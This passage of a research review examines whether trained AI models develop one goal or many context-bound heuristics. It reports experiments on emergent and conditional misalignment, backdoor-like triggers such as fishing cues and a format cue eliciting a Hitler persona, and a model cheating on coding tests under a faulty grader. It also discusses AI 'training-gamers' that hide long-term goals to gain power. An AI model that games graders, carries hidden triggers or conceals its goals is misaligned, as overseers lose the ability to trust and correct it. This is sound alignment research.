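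Sycophancy came close to the second case, while unsafe advice usually fell in between. Of the five models trained on unsafe advice about extreme sports and tested on medicine, four had slopes between 0.39 and 0.66 and the fifth had a slope of 0.16. Training for longer or at a different rate mostly moved a model along its line.

Changing which layers could learn had a larger effect. For models trained on medicine and tested on do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.63 when only three early layers could change and 0.37 when only three late layers could. So the same training can have broader or narrower effects depending on which layers it changes. Ordinary training seems to favour the broader effects. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried various training schedules and found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well while doing less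 damage elsewhere.

Some of the evidence for broad traits is fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found that a few good examples were enough to undo the misalignment, but this result turned out to depend largely on differences in response length. When the lengths were similar, models could become misaligned and realigned repeatedly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that changing the judge or threshold substantially shifts the measured rate of misalignment for the same answers, and that the usual measure doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. These problems make the exact rates unreliable, but they don't explain why altering a few internal directions changes behaviour on many topics.

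### Remedies that leave a trigger behind

Developers can reduce emergent misalignment by mixing the bad examples with harmless ones, training on harmless examples afterwards, or changing the prompts in the bad examples so that the behaviour looks acceptable. Dubiński and colleagues found that each method could make a model look safe on ordinary questions while leaving it misaligned when a question resembled the bad examples. They call this conditional misalignment.

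One experiment used recipes that contained poison if and only if they contained fish. GPT-4o trained on 20% poisoned fish recipes and 80% harmless ones gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. But when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user said they were on a road trip.

| Training | Model | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | With a cue from training |
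|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

In the first three rows, the cue was a system prompt instruction to give the answer as a Python string. In the last row, it was a note that the user was preparing materials for a class. This last result qualifies the original finding that the teaching version was harmless, although GPT-4o showed almost no such effect. The third row shows that later harmless training can remove nearly all of the problem.

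The invented calculation suggests why mixing harmless chat into the training data would hide a tendency rather than remove it. Training must still raise z to 3 in coding, but now also keep it at −5 in chat. The smallest change that does both is u = 2.67, v_code = 5.33 and v_chat = −2.67.

| | After insecure code only | After insecure code and harmless chat |
|---|---|---|
| **A request for code** | 95% | 95% |
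| **An ordinary question** | 27% | 0.7% |
| **An ordinary question in a coding format** | 95% | 58% |

The shared tendency has shrunk only from 4 to 2.67. A chat-specific tendency cancels it in ordinary conversation, but a coding format adds 5.33, which is enough to change the behaviour.

When the trigger was present, the models gave harmful advice, endorsed extreme views and deceived users on topics unrelated to the training examples. So the behaviour appears in a narrow context but affects a broad range of topics, whereas the mouse's habits were narrow in both respects.

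In an earlier paper, *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* (2025), Betley and others trained GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless-looking questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Each question asked for the answer in a distinctive format, and the training data also included 3,000 ordinary examples. The resulting model normally identified itself as ChatGPT and behaved well. When a prompt asked for the distinctive format, the separate facts combined into a Hitler persona and the model became broadly misaligned.

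Dubiński and colleagues then tried to prevent this with an inoculation prompt, an instruction added during training to make the unwanted behaviour seem expected. They used "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most of the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. Restoring the inoculation prompt raised the inoculated models' rate to close to 100%.

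Prompts that merely resembled the inoculation prompt also worked as triggers, including "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite. This fits the idea that a heuristic's influence depends on how closely the situation resembles those in training. That resemblance depends on how the network represents situations, which can follow shared words more closely than meaning, so an observer who reasons from meaning will mispredict the triggers. The same prompt could also have no effect on one model and a 90% effect on another with the same training. A different inoculation prompt left a much narrower set of triggers.

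These experiments trained models to copy given answers, often written by another model, whereas reinforcement learning rewards a model's own attempts. Misalignment under the inoculation prompt fell from 21.6% to 11.6% when GPT-4.1 learned to give false trivia answers from its own output instead of another model's. In DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training examples was associated with a fall from 18.4% to 3.1%. Locality may therefore be weaker in models that learn by reinforcement.

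### Goblins and other habits rewarded under one prompt

One case of reinforcement learning comes from a commercial product rather than a planned experiment. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. The cause was the training for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, in which the reward tended to favour answers with creature words.

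Responses under ChatGPT's "Nerdy" prompt made up 2.5% of its output but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. This looks like a habit bound to its context. But during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the "Nerdy" prompt as with it, although only answers under that prompt earned the reward.

In the invented calculation, increasing u multiplies the rate of a rare behaviour by about the same factor in every context. The training may therefore have mostly strengthened a tendency to use creature words across contexts, adding to the effect of a prompt that already encouraged playful language. The habit also spread because developers reused some of the models' answers as examples for later training, so GPT-5.5, which never launched with the "Nerdy" personality, mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 did.

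Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, asked when a habit stays with the prompt under which a model learned it. They fine-tuned 120 models, covering every combination of two original models, 15 system prompts and four behaviours, one of which was mentioning goblins. They measured how local each habit was as

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

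Habits learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while habits learned under more unusual prompts often did not. The further a prompt moved the network's activity from its usual state before fine-tuning, the narrower the habit learned under it tended to be, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a default persona influences behaviour under every prompt, so training that alters it affects behaviour under all of them.

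They also changed the distance deliberately, by using ordinary web text to train a model to respond under a "Playful Mentor" prompt as it would with no system prompt. When they then taught it to cheat on coding tests under that prompt, the narrowness of the cheating was −0.1 percentage points, so the cheating was not confined to the prompt. Without the first step, the same training gave a narrowness of 18.5 points. This is a problem for predicting a heuristic's scope from its training examples alone, because the scope also depends on what the model had already learned.

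A model that discovered cheating through reinforcement learning cheated very broadly. After Qwen3-4B was trained on programming problems with a faulty grader, it cheated in 49.8% of its answers under the training prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that forbade cheating. When the researchers penalised changes to how the model behaved when it had no system prompt, the model hardly cheated under any prompt, including the training prompt.

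Language models also learn local habits that their developers didn't plan. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3. Developers train such models on many separate datasets, each with its own style and purpose, and the models learn accidental links between style and purpose. For example, a model may reject a true statement because of the format of the question.

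### Alice and Bob

Training in one context can also make behaviour worse in another. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built models in which this happens. They start from a model that behaves like a mixture of several policies:

π_w(y | x) = Σ_i w_i·π_i(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and w_i is the probability of responding according to policy π_i. Each policy can behave differently on different kinds of prompt. Suppose that training can't change the policies themselves, only their weights, which depend on adjustable numbers η_i:

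w_i = e^(η_i) / Σ_j e^(η_j)

Let r_i be the average reward that policy i earns on the training prompts, and r̄ the average for the whole mixture. Following the gradient of r̄ then changes each number at the rate

dη_i/dt = w_i·(r_i − r̄)

With two equally likely policies that earn 0.6 and 0, r̄ is 0.3, so the first policy's number rises at a rate of 0.15 and the second's falls at the same rate. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the weight of every policy that earns less than the maximum goes to zero. Only reward on the training prompts matters, so a policy can keep its weight even if it behaves terribly on all other prompts.

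They demonstrated this with Gemma 3 1B, a small 2025 model from Google. Each prompt contained a multiple-choice science question and a label, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". The researchers first trained the model on examples of two policies. One policy began each response with "I am Alice", answered correctly under label A and refused under label B. The other began with "I am Bob" and did the reverse. Afterwards, the model responded as Alice or Bob about equally often under either label.

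Reinforcement learning then trained the model on label A alone, rewarding correct answers but not the use of a particular name. The model came to respond as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to 0 under label B, although the questions were the same.

The model could still answer science questions under label A nearly as well as the original Gemma model, which scored 0.65, but someone who tested it only under label B would think it had lost its knowledge of science. Under label B it refused to answer rather than answering wrongly, because training had made Alice's policy more likely and that policy includes refusing under label B. When the researchers trained on label B instead, Bob's policy became dominant and accuracy under label A fell sharply.

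Accuracy under label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, less than the doubling one might expect from Alice becoming twice as likely. The starting figure was too high for a doubling because the researchers took the model's single most likely response to each question, which exaggerates small differences between the policies. In a preliminary test with randomly sampled responses, accuracy doubled from 0.30 to 0.60.

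The model had a shared ability to answer science questions and two sets of rules about when to use it, and the reward selected a whole set. Two simpler accounts do not predict the accuracy measured under label B. If answering under each label were a separate local heuristic, training on label A would have left accuracy under label B at about 0.40. If the model had one skill and one goal of answering correctly, accuracy under label B should have risen too.

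The effect also appeared in three other models, the largest with 27 billion weights, and in a version with 20 policies. In another version, each policy answered questions labelled with years up to a cutoff and refused those labelled with later years. Training on 2025 and then on 2026 improved accuracy for each year in turn, but accuracy for 2027 stayed at zero.

Barzdukas and colleagues installed these policies on purpose, with obvious labels and names. Their experiments show that such a failure is possible, but not how often it occurs in models where nobody has installed such policies.

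They connect the idea to an older view of language models as mixtures of personas, which training narrows down. If that view is roughly right, it could explain emergent misalignment. Training on insecure code would favour every persona likely to write it, including some that would also praise dictators. If the user in the training examples asks for insecure code for a class, a helpful teacher would also write it, so training favours the malicious personas less.

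### Consistency within one question

Alice and Bob also show what a common measure of consistency can miss. Hägele and colleagues divided error into bias and variance, and they call the share that comes from variance error-incoherence. It was higher on questions that took longer reasoning. Among attempts at the same question, it was also higher in the longer ones. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions but equally or less consistent on the hardest ones.

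Error-incoherence doesn't support reading inconsistent errors as a sign of many competing heuristics, or consistent errors as a sign of a single goal. Suppose Alice and Bob are always correct when they answer, and each response scores 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Before reinforcement learning, the model answers half the time under either label, so its average score on each question is 0.5. The squared bias and the variance are both 0.25, so the error-incoherence is 0.5. After training on label A, the model makes no errors under that label. Under label B it always refuses, so the squared bias is 1, the variance is 0, and the error-incoherence is 0.

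The model has become perfectly coherent by this measure, yet its behaviour now depends entirely on the label. A heuristic that responds the same way whenever its trigger appears produces no variance within a question, so its errors count as bias. Hägele and colleagues did vary the worked examples before each question in the multiple-choice tests, which could add a little variation from context. But to find context-bound motives, researchers need to keep the options the same, deliberately change the setting, and compare the model's average choices across settings.

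### Preferences in different settings

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested how the task affects the choices of five models, including Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They collected over 1.2 million choices between pairs of options, such as preventing a death in one region or preventing one in another. The models chose either with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Earlier work by Mazeika and colleagues had found that models' choices form coherent rankings that persist when the questions are translated or reworded, but had not varied the task in this way.

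In the main experiment, Trhlik and colleagues used 50 outcomes, such as saving lives, gaining or owing money, a nuclear war, and the shutdown of an AI. They used the choices in each setting to calculate a score for every outcome. The overall order hardly changed between settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. Saving lives stayed above receiving money, which stayed above debt. But on average, 60.8% of outcomes had a significantly different rank in at least one pair of settings.

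One prediction that separates the two models is that an agent with one goal should trade the things it values at a stable rate. For each pair of outcomes, the researchers divided one score by the other and compared the result across the five settings. In the median pair, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. The rate at which models exchanged money for a human life varied by a factor of 1.89. Some of this variation is noise, because the largest of five estimates will always exceed the smallest, and ratios become unstable when a score is close to zero.

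The changes in rank are firmer evidence, and some concerned serious matters. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, preventing an AI from modifying itself ranked above preventing one death for six of seven world regions when the task was a school essay. This was true for two regions when the task was a video script, and for none in the other settings.

In a second experiment, on preferences between countries, changing the setting had a larger effect than incidental changes did. The researchers asked questions such as which of two countries had better "vibes" or was more democratic. In Llama-3.3-70B, 37% of comparisons between settings showed a significant difference, compared with 10% of tests when they only reworded the prompt and 5% when they only changed the randomness of the output.

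Other studies find a similar mixture of stability and sensitivity. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) gave eight models value dilemmas in five versions each. The models made the same choice in all five versions between 57.4% and 69.2% of the time, compared with 6.25% for random choice. The study also reports that at least three of the five choices always agreed, but this is inevitable with only two options. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compared how often 30 models preferred long-term benefits in eight situations, such as running a household. For some models, this rate varied by more than 20 percentage points between situations, while for others it barely changed.

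These results fit a shared ranking that each setting adjusts, which is closer to the weak reading of shard theory than to separate motives for separate contexts. But a model with fixed preferences might also choose differently in a Reddit post because it predicts that the user wants something typical of Reddit. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell a change in preference from a change in what the model infers about the user. One test would be to have a model write the Reddit post and also divide a real budget between the same outcomes, with clear instructions that the budget is unrelated to the post. If the model still divided the budget differently across settings, a prediction about what belongs in a Reddit post would be a poor explanation.

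## Whether many heuristics become one goal

Someone could accept that the bundled model describes mice, small networks and even people, and still expect it to fail for more capable agents. On this view, a collection of heuristics is a stage that agents pass through. An agent that can predict its own behaviour will notice that its motives conflict, and reflection or further training will merge them into one goal that directs one general ability.

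That prediction combines three claims. The first is that the agent's motives become consistent, so it pursues the same things in every setting. The second is that its skills become general, so they work in unfamiliar settings. The third is that its motives and skills become separable, so someone could change what the agent pursues without losing its skills. Each claim can be true without the others, as the examples of three imaginary mice show.

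| The only claim that is true | The mouse |
|---|---|
| **Its motives are consistent** | It always seeks cheese, but it has a different habit for each maze it knows. It is lost in new mazes, and its habits lead only to cheese. |
| **Its skills are general** | It can solve any maze, but it seeks cheese in some and the corner in others. It can only work out routes to those two things, so nobody could send it to an exit. |
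| **Its motives and skills come apart** | It knows one maze, and seeks cheese in one half and water in the other. An engineer can replace either target, and the mouse uses its knowledge of that maze to reach the new one. |

Most arguments for a single goal bear on the first claim and offer little support for the third.

### Strategic shards that avoid the others' triggers

Shard theory itself includes an argument for convergence. Chan's 2022 summary of the theory includes the claim that "agentic" shards, which pursue their aims strategically in every context, will end up in control. For example, a shard for staying healthy might steer a person away from a sweet shop. Nothing then triggers the person's liking for sweets, so it is not reinforced further, while the health shard still is.

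Chan illustrates this with a toy model. Each shard i outputs a number z_i, and the agent follows that shard's advice with probability

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Suppose the health shard and the sweets shard both start at 0, so the person follows each half the time. If reinforcement raises the health shard's number by 1 each month and the other stays at 0, the chance of following the sweets shard falls to 27% after one month, 5% after three and 0.7% after five.

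The sweets shard is still as strong as it was at the start, though. Chan's toy model leaves out contextual activation, which could reverse the result. Suppose the sight of sweets adds 6 to the sweets shard's number. If the person walks into a sweet shop after five months, the sweets shard has 6 against 5, and the person follows it 73% of the time. Avoiding sweets has also given the person no practice at resisting them.

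For the sweets shard to disappear, something must weaken it while it is inactive. Chan suggests that regularization, a pressure towards simpler networks during training, could do this. If every update shrank an unused weight by 1%, the weight would be about 5% of its original size after 300 updates. The shrinking would stop once the agent stopped learning.

The argument also assumes that the agent can predict and avoid situations that trigger its other shards, which is hard for someone who works in a sweet shop, for example. And an agent might have several strategic shards, such as one for health and one for a career. Chan expects agents to become more coherent over time, but is unsure whether this happens because one shard comes to dominate the others or because they merge.

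### Replacing many values with a simpler one

In *Value systematization*, Richard Ngo (2023) describes how values might merge through systematization, the process by which an agent comes to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Scientists do something similar with beliefs, as when general relativity made Newton's mechanics a special case. In ethics, utilitarians start with much the same intuitions as other people but come to care mainly about total welfare. Someone who once valued honesty for its own sake might decide that it matters only as a means to welfare, and start lying whenever that is useful. Ngo is broadly sympathetic to shard theory but thinks its supporters overlook how far such a change could undermine earlier motives.

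Ngo expects agents to trade simplicity against conservatism, which means keeping the values they already have. An invented calculation shows what this trade-off could produce. Suppose an agent has ten local motives, one for each of ten kinds of case, and each takes 4 units of memory. A general value takes 10 units but gives a different verdict in six of the ten kinds of case. The agent could also store exceptions to the general value, at 4 units each. Let λ be how much the agent minds each changed verdict:

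cost = memory + λ × (number of changed verdicts)

| | Memory | Changed verdicts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ten local motives** | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| **The general value alone** | 10 | 6 | 10 + 6λ |
| **The general value with six exceptions** | 34 | 0 | 34 |

If λ is below 4, the agent adopts the general value alone and abandons six of its old verdicts. If λ is above 4, it adopts the general value with exceptions, so it behaves as before in every familiar case and uses the general value only in new ones. If the general value had disagreed with eight of the old verdicts, storing the exceptions would have taken 42 units in all, and a sufficiently conservative agent would have kept its ten motives. A preference for simplicity can therefore lead to one goal, a mixture or no change.

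Ngo thinks both forces will affect AI systems. Training changes a network in small steps, which tends to preserve its existing values, but it also favours simple solutions that generalize well. Early AI systems with general intelligence may systematize less than people do, because artificial networks can be larger than brains and learn from more data, so they have less need for simplicity.

Simplicity can also make values narrower. If an AI valued resources in general and was then trained only in environments where money was the sole resource, it might come to value money alone. Ngo adds that a simple value may require complicated strategies, so systematizing might not make the agent simpler overall.

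The evidence from people is mixed. Ngo notes that people systematize their morals much more than their tastes in food. In the discussion of *Value systematization*, one reader cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's finding that grounding morality in harm is most prominent among educated Westerners. If so, people may learn to systematize from their culture. The same discussion includes chess as an example of expertise that develops in the opposite direction. Players start with general principles about each piece's value, then learn so many exceptions that they come to judge each piece by its relation to the others.

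Another reader objects that someone who values three things for their own sake has no reason to replace them with a fourth that happens to explain them. The fourth would be useful as a shortcut, but the person would still check it against the original three. Ngo replies that local values are often too vague to settle conflicts, and that a capable mind will correct parts of its thinking that don't make sense. But people can settle a conflict by following whichever value feels stronger at the time. Ngo's argument works only if the agent regards this as a defect and cares more about fixing it than about keeping its values as they are. Ngo accepts that the whole idea is very speculative.

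### From heuristics to a single objective

Thane Ruthenis's *Value Formation* (2022) gives a more detailed account of how an agent could get from heuristics to one goal. It starts with an agent that has a world model and many heuristics, in an environment too complex for the heuristics alone. Training therefore adds a planner that can work out how to bring about any state the world model can represent.

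Ruthenis argues that training could not simply direct this planner at the reward. The agent may have no concept of reward yet, and a planner that ignored the heuristics would lose the practical knowledge they contain. So the heuristics control the planner at first. They determine which problems it works on, bias its search and sometimes override its answer. For example, fear can stop a person from considering any plan that involves what they fear.

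The planner would do better if it could use what the heuristics contain, so training favours agents that can work out what their own heuristics respond to and what those heuristics achieve. In the discussion, Ruthenis gives the example of a camper in a forest who is alarmed by crunching noises at night. On reflection, the camper can turn this reaction into an explicit rule, teach it to a child, and avoid camping beside a noisy waterfall. If the camper also works out that the rule is for avoiding an ambush, it makes sense to watch for movement in the grass as well.

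This is a reason to expect skills and motives to separate, because knowledge that was part of one reaction becomes available to any plan. The argument is weaker for skills that people can't put into words, such as balancing on a bicycle. Ruthenis allows that an agent may learn to trust an instinct in certain situations without learning how it works. The skill then remains part of the original reaction, although a planner decides when to use it.

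Ruthenis thinks the agent merges its motives by repeating the same kind of reflection. If two heuristics together keep some third quantity steady, the agent may conclude that it really wants that quantity and stop caring about the first two for their own sake. Ruthenis imagines a vain man who grew up loving expensive cars and silk pillows and decides that he really values status. He would now gladly exchange the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne, which would have made no sense to him as a child.

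Ruthenis gives several reasons for an agent to merge its heuristics into one goal. A general goal is quicker to consult than a long list of local ones, and it still applies in unfamiliar surroundings. It also prevents self-defeating choices. Suppose an agent pays a coin to swap tea for coffee whenever it is in the kitchen, and another to swap coffee for tea whenever it is in the office. Each round trip costs it two coins and leaves it with the drink it started with.

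This loss is a mistake only if the agent doesn't care where it has each drink. If it likes coffee in the kitchen and tea in the office, it got what it paid for. An agent can therefore avoid such losses without wanting the same thing everywhere. A critic in the discussion of *Value Formation* makes a similar point about the theorems people often cite here. The critic sees a utility function as a guide to trade-offs, such as between ice cream and diamonds in a given context, and not necessarily as a target the agent pursues in all contexts.

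The outcome may also depend on the order of events. Ruthenis describes someone who lives where there are few spiders, enjoys reading about them and looking at pictures, and concludes "I like spiders". After moving to a country full of spiders, the person discovers a fear that nothing had triggered before. They may decide that they like spiders only from a distance, or suppress the fear. Someone who had experienced the interest and the fear equally often from the start might have concluded that spiders are quite interesting but frightening.

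Merging can also stop partway. Ruthenis suggests that some heuristics block certain thoughts, which is why some people keep fixed moral rules even when an abstract argument goes against them. When a reader asked why an agent's existing motives would allow it to merge them, Ruthenis replied that most concern only the short term and so would not prevent it, but agreed that the process can freeze at an arbitrary point. The agent ends up with a single goal only if the drive to merge is stronger than the motives that work against it.

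Ruthenis also concludes that a skill such as folding a blanket is a small value, though one too weak to have much influence. This is doubtful, because some of the habits described earlier form through repetition alone, without the agent wanting anything. An agent that inferred its goals from such habits would conclude that it had motives it never had.

### Whether broad training leaves room for many motives

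Chan argues that varied training leaves fewer substitutes for reward. This argument doesn't require an agent to reflect. If each new kind of task ruled out half the remaining substitutes, about one in a thousand would remain after ten kinds. Chan bases the argument partly on research in which rebalancing the training data removed many accidental correlations.

But the argument rules out only substitutes that have the same description everywhere, such as "reach red objects". A patchwork such as "reach the cheese in mazes, pass the tests in programming, and please the reader in essays" still earns full reward on all three kinds of task. Each new kind of task makes the patchwork longer, so broad training favours a single goal only if it also favours simplicity, or if new kinds of task keep appearing before the agent has learned a motive for each.

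Turner objects to inferring what an agent will want directly from what training rewards. A wolf with a sniper rifle would have an enormous advantage over other wolves, but no sequence of mutations produces such a wolf. Similarly, agents trained on video games still die in them. If a glitch in a strategy game gave a huge reward after 300 precise actions, an agent would almost certainly never find it, so training could not reinforce using it.

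These examples show that reward alone doesn't determine what an agent learns, but not that it learns many motives. Someone who predicts many motives also has to explain how training would produce them. Turner concludes that both sides need to study the learning process, including which experiences the agent actually has and which changes to the network are easy to make.

### The argument over diamonds

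In 2022, Turner used shard theory to sketch a way to train an AI to reliably care about diamonds. The task comes from researchers who wanted to learn how to direct a powerful AI at any simple target and chose diamonds because they are easy to define. Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, describes Turner's plan as training an AI around diamonds, adjusting the rewards, and hoping that some concern for diamonds survives as the AI becomes highly capable.

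Soares first objects that training focused on diamonds would not make the AI intelligent. The AI would also have to train in environments that demand thought, and these would reinforce other motives, such as understanding the world or using its memory efficiently. Even its apparent concern for diamonds might be a concern for glittering things, stones cut in certain ways, or being near diamonds, rather than for there being more of them.

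Soares's main objection is that nothing in Turner's plan explains why reflection would favour diamonds over the AI's other motives. For example, many people could not bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one by one, but could drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who noticed this inconsistency might decide to care more about distant victims, or less about nearby ones. The strength of a feeling also doesn't show whether it will survive reflection. A person may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group and feel only slightly uneasy about it, yet side with the unease after thinking it over.

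This is a strong objection to any claim that a trainer can predict where reflection will lead, but it isn't evidence that reflection leads to one goal. Soares also expects the AI to fill the universe with something other than diamonds, which requires it to pursue the outcome of its reflection without limit. An AI with several lasting motives might make some diamonds and spend most of its resources on other things. Soares accepts that this would be some progress, but it would not solve the original problem of building an AI that definitely maximizes one simple thing.

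The critic of *Value Formation* raises a possible defence of Turner's approach, which is that a shard that values people would have no reason to support a plan in which people die. Similarly, a diamond-shard could bid against any change to the AI's values that would lead to fewer diamonds. Ruthenis answers that merging would exploit any gap in what a shard cares about. Suppose an AI cares strongly about people but is indifferent to whether they lose their thumbs, and has a weak taste for cruelty. A compromise between these motives would allow it to tear off people's thumbs.

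The two sides therefore disagree about how much influence a shard has while the agent revises its values. If the shard can assess and block each proposed change, the concern for diamonds could survive in roughly its original form. If the planner works from its own summary of what the shard is for, an error in that summary could be enough to eliminate the concern.

### An altruist who stacks bricks

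Carlsmith doubts whether training can improve an AI's skills without changing its motives. These doubts arise from a worry that an AI with a hidden goal might do well in training solely to keep that goal and gain power later. Under what Carlsmith calls the crystallization hypothesis, such an AI's goal would stop changing because the AI would already be trying to earn as much reward as possible, so training could improve only its ability.

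Carlsmith tests this with a thought experiment. A trillionaire offers a long-lived altruist billions of dollars, to spend on anything, after a million years of stacking bricks in the desert. The altruist has no interest in bricks but accepts. Throughout the million years, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain, reinforcing whatever led to better stacking than expected and weakening whatever led to worse.

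If the altruist's goal were separate from its skills, the machine would make the altruist better at stacking bricks and leave the goal unchanged. Carlsmith thinks it more likely that the altruist would come to love the details of good stacking and feel revulsion at a misplaced brick. The altruist's tastes and habits of attention contribute both to the skill and to what the altruist cares about, so the machine would have trouble improving the skill without changing what the altruist cares about.

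How much would change is uncertain. Carlsmith also imagines attaching the same kind of machine for decades to a factory-farm worker like Bob, the animal lover. The worker might become hardened to the animals nearby but still donate the wages. A million years of adjustment for one task is an extreme case, and shorter or more varied training might leave more of the original values intact.

Carlsmith suggests that, under strong enough pressure, the altruist in the example might become obsessed with bricks. That agent would have one consistent motive, but its motive and its skill would still be bundled. The example therefore doesn't support the idea that an agent must keep many motives.

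Even a separate goal slot might not keep a goal stable. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with pointing out that if an AI earns reward only to gain power later, its behaviour in training is the same whether it ultimately wants paperclips or staples. Training would therefore do nothing to prevent one goal from drifting into the other.

*Ah Motiva 2* (2025) argues that values, at least in people, are not a separate part of the mind. It holds that a single human value is not one piece of brain matter, one concept or one plan. Meeting an old friend may bring a moment of warmth, but the feeling can fade without reviving the habits that once made up the friendship. The essay leaves open whether a more coherent mind would separate its values from the rest of its thinking.

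### When a kludge does as well as a single goal

Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioral selection model compares motives by how much they increase their own future influence, which they do by causing behaviour that training reinforces. Under a simple model of reinforcement learning, three kinds of motive can gain influence equally well. The first is a desire for reward itself, or for something closely tied to being selected. The second is a long-term goal that leads the agent to seek reward as a means to power. The third is what they call a kludge, a set of local motives that together produce the most highly rewarded behaviour.

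They suggest measuring a heuristic's influence by disabling it and calculating how much the agent's choices change. If p(a) is the normal probability of action a and q(a) is its probability with the heuristic disabled, the influence in that situation is

influence = Σ_a q(a)·ln(q(a)/p(a))

For the mouse with two weights, disabling the corner weight in a training maze lowers the chance of going right from 98% to 69%, an influence of about 0.62. In a maze where the corner isn't visible, the weight has no influence. Measuring influence across many situations could show whether one motive had come to control behavior or whether different motives still controlled it in different settings.

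The main reason to expect a general motive is that it helps with new kinds of task. An agent that wants reward can work out how to get it in an unfamiliar environment, while an agent with a kludge of heuristics may have none that applies. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to language models, which learn general patterns because these help with many texts, whereas memorizing one text helps only with that text.

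This advantage may be small, however. Suppose new kinds of task make up 2% of training and the general motive earns 0.8 more reward on each of them. Its average advantage is 0.016, so a penalty of 0.02 for the extra reasoning time would outweigh it. Mallen and Shlegeris also point out that developers may use only a handful of reward functions. A kludge with one motive for each would then be enough.

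Other pressures favour different motives. A general motive may take fewer parameters to represent than a long list of local ones, but local motives act faster. Developers also test models and change the training when they dislike the results. This process works against kludges that misbehave visibly, but could favour an AI that hides a long-term goal.

The model describes selection by behaviour and mostly leaves out reflection. Mallen clarified in 2026 that reflection and deliberation might be the main cause of AI motivations. The model therefore counters the argument that reward by itself will eventually eliminate every agent with more than one motive, but it doesn't refute the broader arguments of Ngo or Ruthenis.

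An agent could also have a single overall goal and still rely on local heuristics for most of what it does. Redwood Research's *How training-gamers might function (and win)* (2025), by Vivek Hebbar, models capable agents as a combination of higher-level goals, explicit reasoning and learned heuristics. Training-gamers are AI systems that try to do well in training as a means to something else. Mallen and Shlegeris use Hebbar's account to explain how such an agent could be as fast as a kludge. It uses the heuristics in familiar situations, but it must recognize when to override them, or it will behave just like a kludge.

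An agent with this combination would have consistent motives, but its skills would not be fully separate from them. If an engineer changed its overall goal, the agent would choose differently among its heuristics but would be slow at anything they didn't cover. It could also fail to override a heuristic, as happened when the chess network found a winning line but its preference for safe play prevailed.

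### Acting from a practice

Peli Grietzer, who worked on the maze-solving network with Mini and Turner, argues in *After Orthogonality* (2026) that reflection need not lead to any goal. On this account, rational people act from practices, such as mathematics, friendship or art. A practice includes characteristic actions, dispositions to perform them, standards for judging them and the resources they need, and these develop and sustain one another. Someone devoted to mathematics tries to promote good mathematics by doing good mathematics, a pattern Grietzer generalizes as "promote x x-ingly".

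The main example comes from the mathematician Terence Tao, who observes that good mathematics of one kind tends to lead to good mathematics of many other kinds. Tao also describes a hard-to-define sense that a piece of work is "on to something". For Grietzer, a mathematician with this sense is judging both what is worth doing now and what will lead to good work later. In the bundled model, this sense is part of both the motive and the skill.

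Grietzer describes a kind of reflection that is almost the opposite of systematization. Suppose someone values honesty and notices that it usually makes people better off. A utilitarian may conclude that only welfare matters and that honesty is a means to it. Grietzer would take the same connection as evidence that honesty is a real part of a good life, because the things worth valuing tend to support one another. An agent that reflected this way could bring its values into harmony without reducing them to one.

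For general virtues such as honesty or kindness, Grietzer proposes a rule for choosing actions:

value of an action = f(how x the action is) + g(how much x is expected to follow from it)

Here x is the virtue, and f and g both have upper limits, with g's limit lower than f's. Suppose f can reach at most 10 and g at most 3. A frank answer might score 8 for its own honesty and 1 for the honesty it encourages later, for a total of 9. A slightly less frank answer that encouraged much more honesty later could score 7 + 3 = 10, and the agent would prefer it. But a lie that scored 1 for its own honesty could never total more than 4, however much honesty it encouraged later.

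A factored agent could use this rule as instructions for its planner. The rule ranks actions partly by their character, but an engineer could still replace honesty with kindness in the formula. Grietzer's claim about judgement is a stronger reason to doubt that motives and skills can be separated. If recognizing excellent mathematics takes mathematical skill, nobody could give the aim of doing excellent mathematics to an agent that lacked the skill. But a mathematician may still use that skill for other aims, such as winning a prize or breaking a code.

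Grietzer also argues that practices are stable under selection. When a kind act makes people kinder, its success reinforces kindness in the agent and in others. An agent that pursues a goal by any means may reinforce something different. If a government tries to protect democracy with a secret police force, and increases the force's funding whenever it reports finding an enemy, the force may grow until it distorts the government's original aim.

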